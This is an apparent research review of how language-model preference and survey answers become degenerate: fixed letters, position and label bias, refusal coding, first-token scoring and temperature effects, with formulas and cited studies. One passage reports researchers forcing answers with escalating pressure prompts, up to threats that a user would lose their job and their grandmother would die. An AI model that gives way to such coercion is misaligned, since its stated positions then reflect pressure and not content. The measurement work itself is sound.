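# Detecting degenerate and invariant answers in language-model preference and survey studies

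## What preference studies ask of a model, and when an answer says nothing

In a preference study, researchers ask a language model (a program trained to continue text) to choose between options, rate them, price them or state a view, and infer a preference from the answers. Any such procedure is an elicitation. Some researchers want to learn about the model itself. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave 23 models choices among 500 described outcomes to study the goals and values of AI systems. Other researchers want to learn about people, so they prompt a model to answer a questionnaire as a given person would. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) notes that companies now sell such answers as a substitute for fieldwork. Both uses assume that the answer depends on what the question is about. A degenerate answer breaks that assumption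 because it stays fixed, or varies only by chance, when the content that should decide it changes.

Suppose a researcher writes twenty dilemmas, each with two courses of action marked A and B, and the model answers "A" to all twenty. The model may tend to answer "A" whatever the options are. It may be following a firm rule, such as always choosing the honest option, which the researcher happened to mark A each time. It may be indifferent and answer "A" only because the question gives it no way to say so. Or the parser, the code that turns the model's text into a letter, may be wrong. For example, a parser that looks for the first capital A would record "A" for a response that begins "A difficult question".

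The twenty answers are identical in all four cases, so the researcher needs information from outside the answers to tell the cases apart. If a coin flip had decided which course went under A in each dilemma, a firm rule about content would produce twenty A's with a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, roughly one in a million, so the researcher could rule it out. Randomizing the order would not distinguish a habit of answering A from indifference or a broken parser.

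In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas, 40 times each, and swapped the labels on half of the draws. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "B" on 95% of draws, and its usual letter stayed the same on all 18 dilemmas when the options changed places. GPT-5.5's usual letter changed on all 18, as it should when a model chooses by content. The study's first parser accepted an A or a B from anywhere in a reply, so it counted 26 of Claude Haiku 4.5's replies to one dilemma as choices when they were refusals or hedges such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". This made Haiku appear to have a fixed letter on that dilemma, but the pattern disappeared under a stricter parsing rule.

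### The formats of elicitation

In a forced choice, the model must pick one option from a list, usually of two. Mazeika and colleagues present two outcomes as Option A and Option B, ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and tell the model to respond with only "A" or "B". One of their examples compares saving a child from terminal illness with saving the weights of an OpenAI model from permanent deletion. The format yields clean data, but a single letter doesn't show whether the model's preference is strong, weak or absent. Some researchers therefore add a neutral option. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) also lets models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

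With a rating scale, a model scores one item at a time. A prompt might read: "How important is it for a child to be honest? Answer with a number from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (extremely important)." The model can rate every item highly because it never has to choose between them.

Researchers can also ask a model for a price or another number: "What is the smallest sum, in dollars, for which you would agree to the deletion of this conversation?" The model has no options to favour, but it could still give the same round figure for every good. Some studies obtain numbers indirectly. Mazeika and colleagues compute exchange rates between outcomes from many forced choices, without ever asking the model for a rate.

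In free text, the model answers a question such as "Should the city close its centre to cars? Give your view in a few sentences" in its own words. It can't keep choosing the same letter, because the question has no lettered options. But to compare the answer with a survey, the researcher must still sort it into a category. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) contains a two-step procedure for this, in which a second prompt includes the model's statement and a question about whether it expresses a preference for exactly one of the listed options. Like the parser above, this sorting step can fail in its own ways.

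The persona format puts a description of a person before any of these questions. One prompt from Mazeika and colleagues begins "You are Joe Biden" and then presents the usual forced choice. A model prompted this way is a simulated respondent. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, to compare the model's answers to 15 attitude questions with that participant's own.

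### Kinds of degenerate answer

Each format can produce its own kinds of empty answers. Any of these patterns could also be a true report, and a researcher has to rule that out before calling the answer degenerate.

| Degenerate answer | What the data look like | Innocent reading to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed letter | "B" every time, whichever option stands there | The preferred option stood under B each time, or the model is indifferent and uses "B" as a placeholder |
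| Fixed scale point | 3 out of 5, or 5 out of 5, for every item | The items do deserve the same rating |
| Fixed content | The cautious action in every scenario, whatever the stakes | A firm rule that covers all the scenarios in the set |
| Constant neutrality or refusal | "Depends", or no answer, to every question | The question leaves out facts that a careful answer needs |
| Uniform randomness | Every option equally often, on every question | Real indifference, or an evenly divided population that the model imitates |
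| Same answer for every persona | The young socialist and the old conservative agree on everything | People of all these kinds do agree on the question |

Most real cases are matters of degree. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, reports that models use a narrower range of a rating scale than people do, though not just a single point, even when the prompt tells them not to give socially desirable answers. The tendency to choose the same letter regardless of content also varies. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), where models chose between two texts, the share of items decided by position ranged from 0.08 to 0.84. Indifference may be an innocent explanation for a fixed letter. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gives this some support, since it finds position bias mainly in choices between options that the model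 values nearly equally.

Constant neutrality is perhaps the hardest to judge from the outside. When Mahajan and colleagues asked 24 models to compare pairs of abstract values, the share of neutral answers ran from 48.2% to 100%. "Depends" is a respectable answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, since the question gives no situation, and the paper itself calls it a valid stance for complex moral scenarios. A researcher can press the point by supplying the situation. If the answer is still "depends" after the prompt has settled what it was supposed to depend on, the innocent reading loses most of its appeal. (A model may still regard the two sides as incomparable, so it does not lose all of it.)

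Comparing answers across questions can help detect uniform randomness. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models. The real population splits almost evenly on the question about sex, but nearly everyone answers "No" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. After the researchers averaged over all orders of the options, the answers from base models (those without further training to follow instructions) were close to uniform across the questions. An even split could reflect the population on the question about sex, but not on the one about recent births.

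The last row of the table needs a qualification, because simulated respondents rarely give the same answer for all personas. In the data of Suchecki and Florès, the persona accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in those of the matched humans. The models' answers change with the description, but they lack the disagreement found among real people who share a description.

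### Entropy and the utility model

Two pieces of mathematics recur in this literature. Entropy measures how spread out a set of answers is. If option i receives a share pᵢ of the answers, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where an option with a share of zero adds nothing. For a 50/50 split between two options, each option contributes 0.5 × 1, and H is 1 bit, the highest value that two options allow. For a 90/10 split, H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. A constant answer has an entropy of zero. With k options the ceiling is log₂ k, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divide by the ceiling and report a normalised entropy, which makes questions with different numbers of options comparable.

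The entropy of a model's answers depends on whether it is computed over the letters or the options they stand for. Suppose a study offers two options and counterbalances them, so that each appears equally often in each position. A model that always answers "B" then has an entropy of 0 bits over letters and 1 bit over options, while a model that always prefers the same option has 1 bit over letters and 0 over options. Choosing at random with equal probability gives 1 bit for both. Low entropy therefore doesn't prove that answers are degenerate, nor does high entropy prove that they are considered, and readers can't interpret a reported entropy without knowing which of the two was measured.

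Won and colleagues compare a model that always answers "B" to a student who marks the first option without reading the question. An examiner who swaps the options on half of the papers will give that student a score of exactly 50%, and may mistake it for balanced judgement. They argue that a share near one half can come from a balanced view, a weak preference or always choosing the same letter.

A utility model gives each option a score and predicts choices from differences in score. In its basic form, the probability that a respondent chooses x over y is

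P(x ≻ y) = σ(uₓ − u_y), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When two options have equal scores, the model gives each a 0.5 probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scored option to 0.73, and a lead of 2.2 raises it to 0.90. Adding the same number to every score changes no prediction, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. The model is fitted by finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Mazeika and colleagues use the closely related Thurstonian model, which represents each option's utility as a bell curve with its own mean and width instead of a single number.

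A computer can fit utility scores to any set of choices, so the existence of scores is no evidence of a preference. Suppose a respondent always picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. No scores can reproduce this circle. The best fit gives all three options the same score and predicts 50/50 for every pair, which is badly wrong each time. Now suppose a second respondent answers "A" to everything, in a study that averages over both orders of the options. Every pair comes out at 50/50, so the scores are again equal, but this time they match the averaged data perfectly. The two respondents answer differently yet receive the same utilities. Evidence of a preference has to come from how far apart the scores are and how well they predict choices not used in the fitting. Mazeika and colleagues do check predictions of this kind, and they take a good fit as a sign that models have coherent values.

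### Satisficing in human surveys

Survey researchers knew about empty answers long before anyone gave a questionnaire to a language model. The standard account comes from the psychologist Jon Krosnick, whose *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) proposes that some people give a merely satisfactory answer when a good one would take a lot of mental work. He called this satisficing, a word he took from Herbert Simon. His later review, *Survey Research* (1999), divides answering into four steps: interpreting the question, searching memory, forming a judgement, and translating that judgement into one of the options. In weak satisficing a person takes all four steps carelessly, while in strong satisficing they skip the search and the judgement and pick an option that looks defensible.

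Krosnick's list of the resulting strategies overlaps heavily with the table above. People take the first acceptable option, agree with any statement they are given, endorse the status quo, give every object in a set the same rating, say "don't know", or choose at random.

An earlier study shows that giving many items the same rating can hide how people's values are related. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, used a question from the 1980 General Social Survey, which asked Americans to rate the importance of thirteen qualities in a child, such as honesty and good manners. Almost 10% gave all thirteen the same rating, and another 10.9% did so for all but one or two. Earlier research that had people rank the qualities found that those who value obedience tend not to value independent judgement. In the full set of ratings, the correlation between these two values was only −0.12. It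 strengthened to as much as −0.47 as Krosnick and Alwin removed the people who barely distinguished among the qualities. They admit that their measure of satisficing is crude, since low variation in a person's ratings can also reflect a sincere view, such as that all thirteen qualities are extremely important.

*Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) extends the idea to language models and pairs the known habits of survey respondents with similar ones in models. The outputs look alike, but it is much less clear whether the causes do. Krosnick names three conditions that make satisficing more likely: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation, which fatigue makes worse. Ability has a plausible counterpart in models, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that small models choose the letter "A" so often because they cannot yet handle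 multiple-choice questions at all. Motivation is harder to translate, because a model has no interview to finish.

The closest thing to effort in a language model is the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Won and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8, even at its maximum effort setting, wrote reasoning on only 127 of 720 single-letter questions, which somewhat resembles a survey respondent making little effort. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a fixed letter on all 18 dilemmas, but on only 4 when the researchers used a configuration that let it reason. On a later model, however, a higher effort setting raised the share of answers with reasoning from zero to 21.8%, and fixed letters remained as common as before. Saving effort may partly explain the fixed letters in some models, but it is unlikely to be the full explanation.

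Models' answer patterns also differ in detail from people's. People who read a list favour the options near the top, which Krosnick explains by the order in which they consider them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models favour the label "A" even when it is not at the top, which fatigue halfway down a list cannot explain. Training is another possible cause, and it has no close human equivalent. Suchecki and Florès cite evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's outputs less diverse, though they add that this does not establish why their own data vary so little. A developer may also have trained a model to avoid taking sides, in which case it answers "depends" because training rewarded that answer, not to avoid work. Survey designers reduce satisficing by making questions easier and respondents more willing. Easier questions might help a weak model, but neither remedy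 would obviously change a habit learned in training.

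## How an answer is read off the model, and how the reading can create a constant

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. To record an answer, researchers either read the probabilities of the option letters or let the model write a reply and extract a choice from it. They must also decide what to record when a reply contains no choice. Any of these steps can turn varied output into a constant record, or produce numbers that make a constant answer look like balanced judgement.

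### First-token scoring

First-token scoring uses only the probabilities for the first token of the reply. In the version Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used, the prompt ends in "Answer:", and the researcher takes the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on and rescales them to add up to one. The method takes little compute and gives a probability for every option instead of the single choice in a written reply.

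The rescaling discards everything else the model might have written. Suppose "I", the start of "I can't choose", has a probability of 0.97, while "A" has 0.02 and "B" has 0.01. After rescaling, the recorded preference for A is 67%, although the model would decline almost every time. If "A" is more probable than "B" on every question, a model that constantly refuses is recorded as constantly preferring "A". *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) discards tokens in this way, giving the example of "As" at the start of "As an AI model I cannot...".

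Some of the probabilities may also be missing. OpenAI's interface gave Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues only the five most probable tokens. They assigned each missing letter the lower of the leftover probability and the smallest probability they could see. Two missing letters therefore get the same value, which looks like indifference between those options.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested whether the first token matches the answer the model goes on to write. They put 414 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys to six chat models, with the options in ten different orders. For each reply, they compared the letter with the highest first-token probability to the choice that a trained classifier found in the full text. The two disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters) and in as few as 13.3% for the largest (70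 billion). Refusals explain much of this disagreement, since the smallest model refused up to 51.4% of the time. Disagreement also arises when a reply opens with words such as "Sure!" before giving its choice.

In one condition, the reading method itself produced a nearly constant answer. To show the format, the researchers' prompt included a sample question that ended in "Answer: C". First-token scoring then recorded "C" for the largest Llama 2 model about 85% of the time, although its written answers were spread more evenly over the options. When the prompt instead told the model to start with a single letter, first-token scoring recorded "C" 32.1% of the time. A researcher who looked only at first tokens in the sample-question condition would have reported a much stronger label bias than the written answers showed.

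Written answers were also more consistent across option orders for five of the six models. Some of that consistency may come from refusals, because a model that refuses in all ten orders is perfectly consistent. A follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), used knowledge questions, which invite fewer refusals. The first-token answer and the written answer disagreed in 10.2% of cases for a Mistral model, which usually began with the option letter, and in 56.8% for Gemma 7B, which usually began with "Answer:". Reordering the options changed Gemma's written answers much less than its first-token answers, while Mistral's were equally stable by either method. Reading a later token for the models with a fixed opening helped only slightly.

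### Newer models and reasoning models

Those results come from models from 2023 and early 2024, and later work shows that the mismatch still depends on the model. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compared the ratings that models wrote with the ratings they gave the highest probability. Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating for 95–99% of items, whereas OLMo did so for as few as 58%. Some of the mismatch arises because a model can write a number as several tokens. Suppose it gives 70 and 75 a probability of 0.2 each, and 80 a probability of 0.3. The most probable number is 80, but the most probable first digit is 7, so a program that picks the most probable token at each step will never write 80.

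*Survey Response Generation* compared eight ways of reading answers, using ten open models and 32 million simulated survey responses. For the larger models, the researchers measured how well a simulated respondent's answers agreed when the options were reversed or their text was replaced with letters. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, first-token scoring reached 0.27, forcing the model to output one of the listed options reached 0.74, and the two-step free-text procedure from the previous section reached 0.76. The researchers advise against using methods based on token probabilities to simulate survey respondents.

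A reasoning model's first token belongs to its reasoning, so the answer has to be read elsewhere. *Survey Response Generation* reads the first token after the reasoning has ended, and still found that token-probability methods produced more invalid replies, especially with reasoning models. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) instead inserts an empty reasoning block, so that the next token begins the reply. After reasoning that ends in favour of B, the letter "B" will have a probability close to 1, even if a fresh run of reasoning would have favoured A. With an empty block, the probabilities describe the model without reasoning, which may not be how people use it.

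A very high first-token probability can also have little to do with the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that recent models put nearly all their probability on one first token when they solve problems with checkable answers. Forcing the models to begin with one of the other top 20 tokens barely changed the share of correct final answers. The first token mostly determined how the solution opened. This finding does not carry over directly to single-letter questions, where the first token is the answer. But it is a reason not to read 99% probability on an opening word as 99% confidence in a choice.

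### Temperature and repeated prompts

If the model writes its reply, a setting called temperature controls how the program picks each token. With temperature T, a token whose original probability is pᵢ gets the probability

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature (T) of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most probable token, so a 60/40 split becomes 69/31 at T = 0.5 and 88/12 at T = 0.2. At T = 0 the program always picks the most probable token. A model that leans 60/40 towards "A" on every question will therefore answer "A" every time, and its recorded answers will be identical to those of a model that puts all its probability on "A".

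Yes/no questions can hide variation in a similar way. In pilot work for *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), four commercial models judged whether people or AI systems had written a set of German chat messages. Each model labelled at most 16% of the AI-written messages "AI" under any of five prompts, so the answers were close to a constant "human". The models also rated their confidence. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings ranked a random AI message above a random human one 69–90% of the time, depending on the prompt, where chance would give 50%. Its output did vary with the text, but almost all of the variation was among "human" answers. GPT-5.4's ratings separated the messages less well (53–73%), and GPT-5.4-mini's tended to rank human messages above AI ones. These are judgements of fact, but a preference question that allows only two answers could lose information in the same way.

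Researchers often repeat a prompt to see whether the answer is stable. At temperature zero this tells them almost nothing, because the program performs the same calculation each time. A model with a 51% probability of "A" and a model with a 99% probability will both give forty A's in forty runs. At temperature 1, the 99% model would give forty A's about two times in three, and the 51% model about twice in a trillion. Forty identical runs at temperature zero are one observation, and a researcher who enters them as forty will get an unjustifiably small margin of error. Changing the wording or the order of the options gives new information even at temperature zero.

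Identical prompts can produce different outputs. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes a query run five times. In the first run, the model gave a score of 3 a probability of 90% and a score of 4 a probability of 10%. In the second, the probabilities were 82% and 18%. Those two replies opened differently, which could explain the change, but the probabilities sometimes differed between identical replies too. One likely cause is rounding. Providers process many requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which numbers are added, which slightly changes the rounded sums. A provider may also update a model without changing its name. Small differences matter most when two tokens are nearly tied, so an answer that flips between runs at temperature zero suggests a near-tie. The share of flips does not estimate the model's probabilities,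 however, because answers at temperature zero are not sampled from them.

### Forced answers and free answers

The next step is to extract a choice from the written reply, and simple rules do this badly. Wang, Ma and colleagues checked several methods against human labels. Searching for an option letter followed by a full stop was right 55% of the time, a chat model given no examples was right 35% of the time, and a classifier trained on 1,000 labelled replies was right 99% of the time. Some replies named two options, such as "C. A little more positively or D. A lot more positively".

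The reply often contains no choice. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues studied this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) using the Political Compass Test, which has four options for each of 62 political propositions, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. They found 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models, 10 of which used prompts intended to make the model pick one of the four options.

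The researchers first showed ten models the options without pressing them to choose one. Three of the four GPT models gave no valid answer to any proposition, and the fourth gave one. The smallest Llama 2 model gave valid answers 6.5% of the time, and the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, did so 75.8% of the time. The researchers then added four prompts of increasing force, from "Only answer with the label" to a claim that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. With these prompts, both GPT-3.5 models gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time, but the GPT-4 models still gave almost none. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but stopped complying when the threats were added. Whether a model gets a political position on this test therefore depends heavily on how it responds to pressure.

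In the last experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B wrote about each of the 62 propositions in forms such as a blog post. GPT-3.5's majority answer changed from "agree" in the multiple-choice format to "disagree" in free text on 19 propositions, and Mistral's did so on 23. Neither model's majority answer changed from "disagree" to "agree" on any proposition.

If answers shift in only one direction between forced choice and free text, either format could be distorting them. The models may tend to agree with any statement in a multiple-choice question, as some human respondents do, or they may tend to disagree with whatever they write about. In a sample of 200 free-text answers that the researchers labelled by hand, 79% disagreed with the proposition. The free-text prompts also told the models to take a clear stance, so those answers were partly forced too. Röttger and colleagues prefer open formats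 because they are closer to how people use these systems, but they recommend limiting any claim about a model's opinions to the setting in which researchers tested it. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses forced choice because it makes large comparisons practical, and presents its results only as positions on the test it used.

### Stock replies

Röttger and colleagues also read 100 of the invalid replies to the unforced questions. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion, typically with a phrase like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". This phrase most plausibly comes from training. Wang and colleagues saw the most refusals in models whose developers had trained them not to give opinions on sensitive subjects, and the newer of two Mistral 7B versions refused more often than the older one.

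The sentence may be true, but if a model writes it about taxes, religion and sex alike, it is no evidence of how the model leans on any of them. It is also weak evidence about whether the model has preferences at all, since a model trained to produce the sentence would produce it whether or not it had preferences.

The rest of the reply can be more informative than its opening. Of the 100 replies, 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only 6 refused to answer. A parser that looks for "As an AI" would give almost all of them the same code, so varied replies would be recorded as a constant and the 22 one-sided replies would be lost. The first token is useful for finding the stock replies. *Do Stop Me Now* classifies replies by type from the first-token probabilities, and for one reasoning model, Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, it reports scores of at least 0.998 out of 1 on every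 measure.

### Coding replies that contain no choice

Researchers commonly drop invalid replies, count them separately, or split each one between the options. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) uses the third rule, adding half a vote to each option for every reply its parser cannot read. The paper fits utilities to forced choices, then tests whether those utilities affect the quality of a model's work.

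The invented data below show what the rules do. A model compares options X and Y in four questions, with 20 replies to each.

| Question | Replies: X / Y / no choice | Dropped: share for X | Own category: X / Y / no choice | Half votes: share for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 / 2 / 0 | 90% of 20 | 90% / 10% / 0% | 90% |
| 2 | 3 / 1 / 16 | 75% of 4 | 15% / 5% / 80% | 55% |
| 3 | 0 / 0 / 20 | no estimate | 0% / 0% / 100% | 50% |
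| 4 | 10 / 10 / 0 | 50% of 20 | 50% / 50% / 0% | 50% |

In question 3 the model always refuses, and in question 4 it always chooses, picking each option half the time. If each refusal counts as half a vote for each option, both questions come out at exactly 50%. The entropy of the answers to question 3 is 0 bits if refusal is its own category, but 1 bit under the half-vote rule, so a constant answer gets the highest possible spread. A utility model then gives X and Y equal scores, as it would if the language model were indifferent. An explicit neutral option would at least make it possible to record indifference separately from refusal.

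Partial refusal has a milder version of the same effect. If a fraction v of the replies is valid and X gets a share s of those, the half-vote rule records

½ + v(s − ½)

so the distance from an even split shrinks in proportion to the valid replies. In question 2, v is 0.2 and s is 0.75, which gives 0.55. In the basic utility model from the previous section, the gap between the two scores falls from 1.10 to 0.20. A model that often refuses to compare, say, religions would seem to value them almost equally.

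The rule exists for a sensible reason. Dropping the replies would leave question 2 resting on four answers from a model that declined 16 times, and those four may not be typical. Half votes keep the question in the data without favouring either option. They probably did little harm in Zhou and Ackerman's study, where the fitted scores predicted at least 88.9% of held-out choices for every model and domain and rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved. Widespread refusal would not produce that pattern, though refusals could still flatten particular comparisons.

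Counting refusals as a separate category keeps the most information, but a utility model with two outcomes can't represent a third, so the researcher has to report the refusal rate next to the scores. *Survey Response Generation* counts invalid replies as wrong when it scores predictions of individual people, but when it compares groups, it leaves out runs with more than 10% invalid values.

### Free-form and structured answers

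Many researchers now avoid invalid replies by using structured output. The model must fill in a form, usually in JSON (a text format for data with named fields), and the software blocks every token that would not lead to a listed option. Every reply is then valid, even when the model would otherwise have declined to answer. Like the rescaling in first-token scoring, this method produces a choice however little probability the model gives the listed options.

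An experiment with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared free-form and structured answers. The experimenter asked the models which of two tasks, drawn from a set of twelve, they would rather do. Ten of the tasks came from an earlier preference study by Anthropic, Claude's developer, and ranged from writing a poem to planning the sabotage of nuclear power plants. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". In the free-form condition, a model could write up to 1,000 tokens, and another model, GPT-4.1 nano, identified which task it had picked, if any. In the structured condition, the model had to select one of the two tasks. The experimenter then fitted utility scores, with "Do nothing" set to zero.

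Each task's score had the same sign in both formats, so the format did not change which tasks each model placed above or below doing nothing. The sizes of the scores differed substantially between formats, and for some tasks the confidence intervals did not overlap. In free form, both models frequently refused to choose between two tasks that they ranked low, which left fewer choices and much wider intervals for those tasks. For example, Haiku wrote "I won't work on either option" when asked to pick between Holocaust denial and extremist indoctrination.

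Unlike the stock replies to the Political Compass Test, these refusals depend on the content. They were common for harmful pairs, so they carry information about what the model rejects. The structured format replaces that information with a ranking of things the model would not do. The experimenter suggests that free-form replies may also differ because they leave room for reasoning. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, since the structured format removed both the room to write and the option to decline. A form with a reasoning field and a "neither" option would help tell them apart.

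### Checks on the raw output

Most of these errors are easy to see in the raw replies but very hard to see in a table of answer letters, so the first requirement is to save the full text of every reply, along with the temperature, length limit, date and exact model version. The length limit matters because a reasoning model can reach it before answering, and the empty reply then looks like a refusal.

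The researcher should then hand-label some replies from every model and condition, including replies the parser accepted. Röttger and colleagues did this with 200 free-text answers and found that their classifier, GPT-4, agreed with the human labels at least 99% of the time. It also helps to run the parser on made-up replies with known answers, such as a refusal that mentions both letters. If the study uses token probabilities, the equivalent check is to add up the probability on the option letters before rescaling. A total of 0.03 means the model was about to write something else, and the researcher should let it finish a sample of replies to find out what.

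The researcher next counts valid choices, refusals, unreadable replies and cut-off replies for each question and each order of the options. An average refusal rate of 10% could mean a few refusals on every question or complete refusal on one question in ten. The half-vote rule would make the refused questions look like perfect indifference only in the second case. Counting the distinct replies to each prompt shows whether forty runs produced forty different texts or the same text every time. Finally, the researcher can calculate the main result under each of the three coding rules. If the result changes with the rule, it depends on the replies in which the model made no choice, and those need an explanation before anyone fits a utility to the rest.

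## Answers fixed on a letter, a position or a scale point

A model's choices may be clear in every reply but have little to do with the content of the options. The model may favour the letter "A", the first place in a list, the word "yes" or the number 4. Tests for these habits all repeat the question with the options, labels or wording reversed, and check whether the answer follows the content or stays on the same letter, position, word or number.

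### The two-order test

Suppose a study shows options x and y many times in each order. Let a be the rate at which the model chooses x when x comes first, and b the rate when x comes second. Two numbers summarise the result:

order-averaged preference: m = (a + b) / 2

position effect: d = (a − b) / 2

| Respondent | a | b | m | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first option ("A") | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
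| Tosses a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always takes x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prefers x, with some pull to the first place | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The first two respondents have the same order-averaged preference and differ only in the position effect, so they look identical in a study that publishes only m. If the study also publishes d, readers can recover both original values, a = m + d and b = m − d.

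In one of Won and colleagues' dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 runs of each order. Its m was exactly 0.5 and its d was −0.5. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options changed places and chose the same side of the dilemma 93% of the time.

The two numbers also limit each other. Since a and b must lie between 0 and 1,

|d| ≤ ½ − |m − ½|

so a complete position effect forces m to one half. This explains a correlation in the same study. Across the nine models, the share of dilemmas with a fixed letter correlated at −0.986 with an index of how far m lay from one half. Won and colleagues call this a structural consequence and not a finding. The index made Opus, Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash look like the least committed models, and they were also the three with the most fixed letters. A ranking of the nine by decisiveness would mostly have ranked their letter habits.

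Both m and d come with sampling error. With n runs in each order, each has a standard error of

½ √[(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / n]

For a fair coin and 20 runs per order this is about 0.08, so a position effect of 0.1 on a single question could easily be chance. Won and colleagues count a letter as fixed if it is the more frequent one in both orders. A fair coin would meet this criterion 34% of the time, because 20 tosses tie with a probability of 17.6% and otherwise either letter is equally likely to lead, which gives 0.824² / 2. Opus had a fixed letter on 11 of 18 dilemmas, which is unlikely at that rate (p ≈ 0.017). Sonnet had one on 9, which could plausibly be chance (p ≈ 0.12), and the researchers leave open whether it favors a letter.

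Averaging d over many questions can hide position bias, because a model that favours the first option on half of the questions and the second on the rest has an average d of zero. Averaging the absolute values prevents this cancellation, but noise alone then produces a positive average, which would be about 0.06 for the coin with 20 runs per order. It is safest to report both averages, along with the value a coin would give.

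Many studies ask only once in each order and report a flip rate, the share of questions on which the model chooses a different option after the swap. If the two answers are independent draws, the expected flip rate is

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = 2m(1 − m) + 2d²

which equals 1 for a fixed letter and 0.5 for a coin. A flip rate of 45% could therefore come from a fixed letter on 45% of the questions or from coin-tossing on 90% of them. The direction of the flips helps to tell these apart. If the researcher counts the questions on which the model took the first option both times, and subtracts those on which it took the second both times, the expected difference is a(1 − b) − b(1 − a), which is a − b, or 2d. A fixed letter puts every flip in one direction, while a coin produces both kinds equally often.

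*Judging the Judges*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues, measures repetition stability, position consistency and preference fairness separately in 15 models that graded other models' work. An earlier version of the paper (2024) found that the models gave highly consistent judgements when the same prompt was repeated, so chance variation could not explain the position bias.

### Longer lists and A-bias

A list of k options has k! possible orders (120 for five options), but rotating the list takes only k orders to put every option in every position once. An option's selection rate averaged over all positions is its order-averaged preference. The share of choices that fall on each position, regardless of which option is there, should be 1/k if position makes no difference.

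Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define A-bias in this way, as

P("A") − 1/k

under random ordering of the options. With two options, the share of choices that fall on the first place is [a + (1 − b)] / 2, or ½ + d, so A-bias is the same quantity as the position effect above. A model that always answers "A" has an A-bias of 0.5 with two options and 0.8 with five, which makes values from questions of different lengths hard to compare. The measure also covers only one letter. With five options, a model that always answers "E" and a model that spreads its answers evenly over B to E both have an A-bias of −0.2, so the full distribution over letters should accompany it.

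Rotation puts each option in every position equally often, but it keeps most neighbours together. If y comes directly before x in the original list, it also does so in four of the five rotations. A model that judges each option against the previous one could therefore still systematically favour some options, and random orders would reduce the problem. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared rotation with other sets of orders that pair each option with each letter once, and found similar results. But its questions had correct answers, which probably leaves less room for comparison effects than questions of taste do.

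Balancing the order of options spreads a model's preference for a position evenly over the options, but does not remove that preference. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas with ten options each, one for each of ten groups of cultures. It measured the association between an option's position and how often the models chose it with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one. The values lay between 0.05 and 0.09, which the paper attributes to its balanced ordering. But if the models had always taken the first option, V would have been very high under the same design. The low values are better read as evidence that the models chose mostly by content, though they pool all 17 models, so a model that favours early positions could cancel out one that favours late positions.

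### Telling letters from places

In an ordinary list "A" always comes first, so a high A-bias can reflect a label bias, a position bias or both. To separate them, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the letters and positions independently. Their question about sex has four layouts, since either letter can come first and be paired with either answer. Different biases produce different patterns in the answers averaged over all four layouts.

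| Respondent | Share of answers "A" | Share of answers in first place | Share of answers "Male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "A" | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always the first option | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Always "Male" | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The researchers ran this test on five families of older open models, with 3,000 random layouts per question. Most questions showed significant label and position biases. Label bias was more common and affected models of all sizes, while position bias weakened more clearly as models grew.

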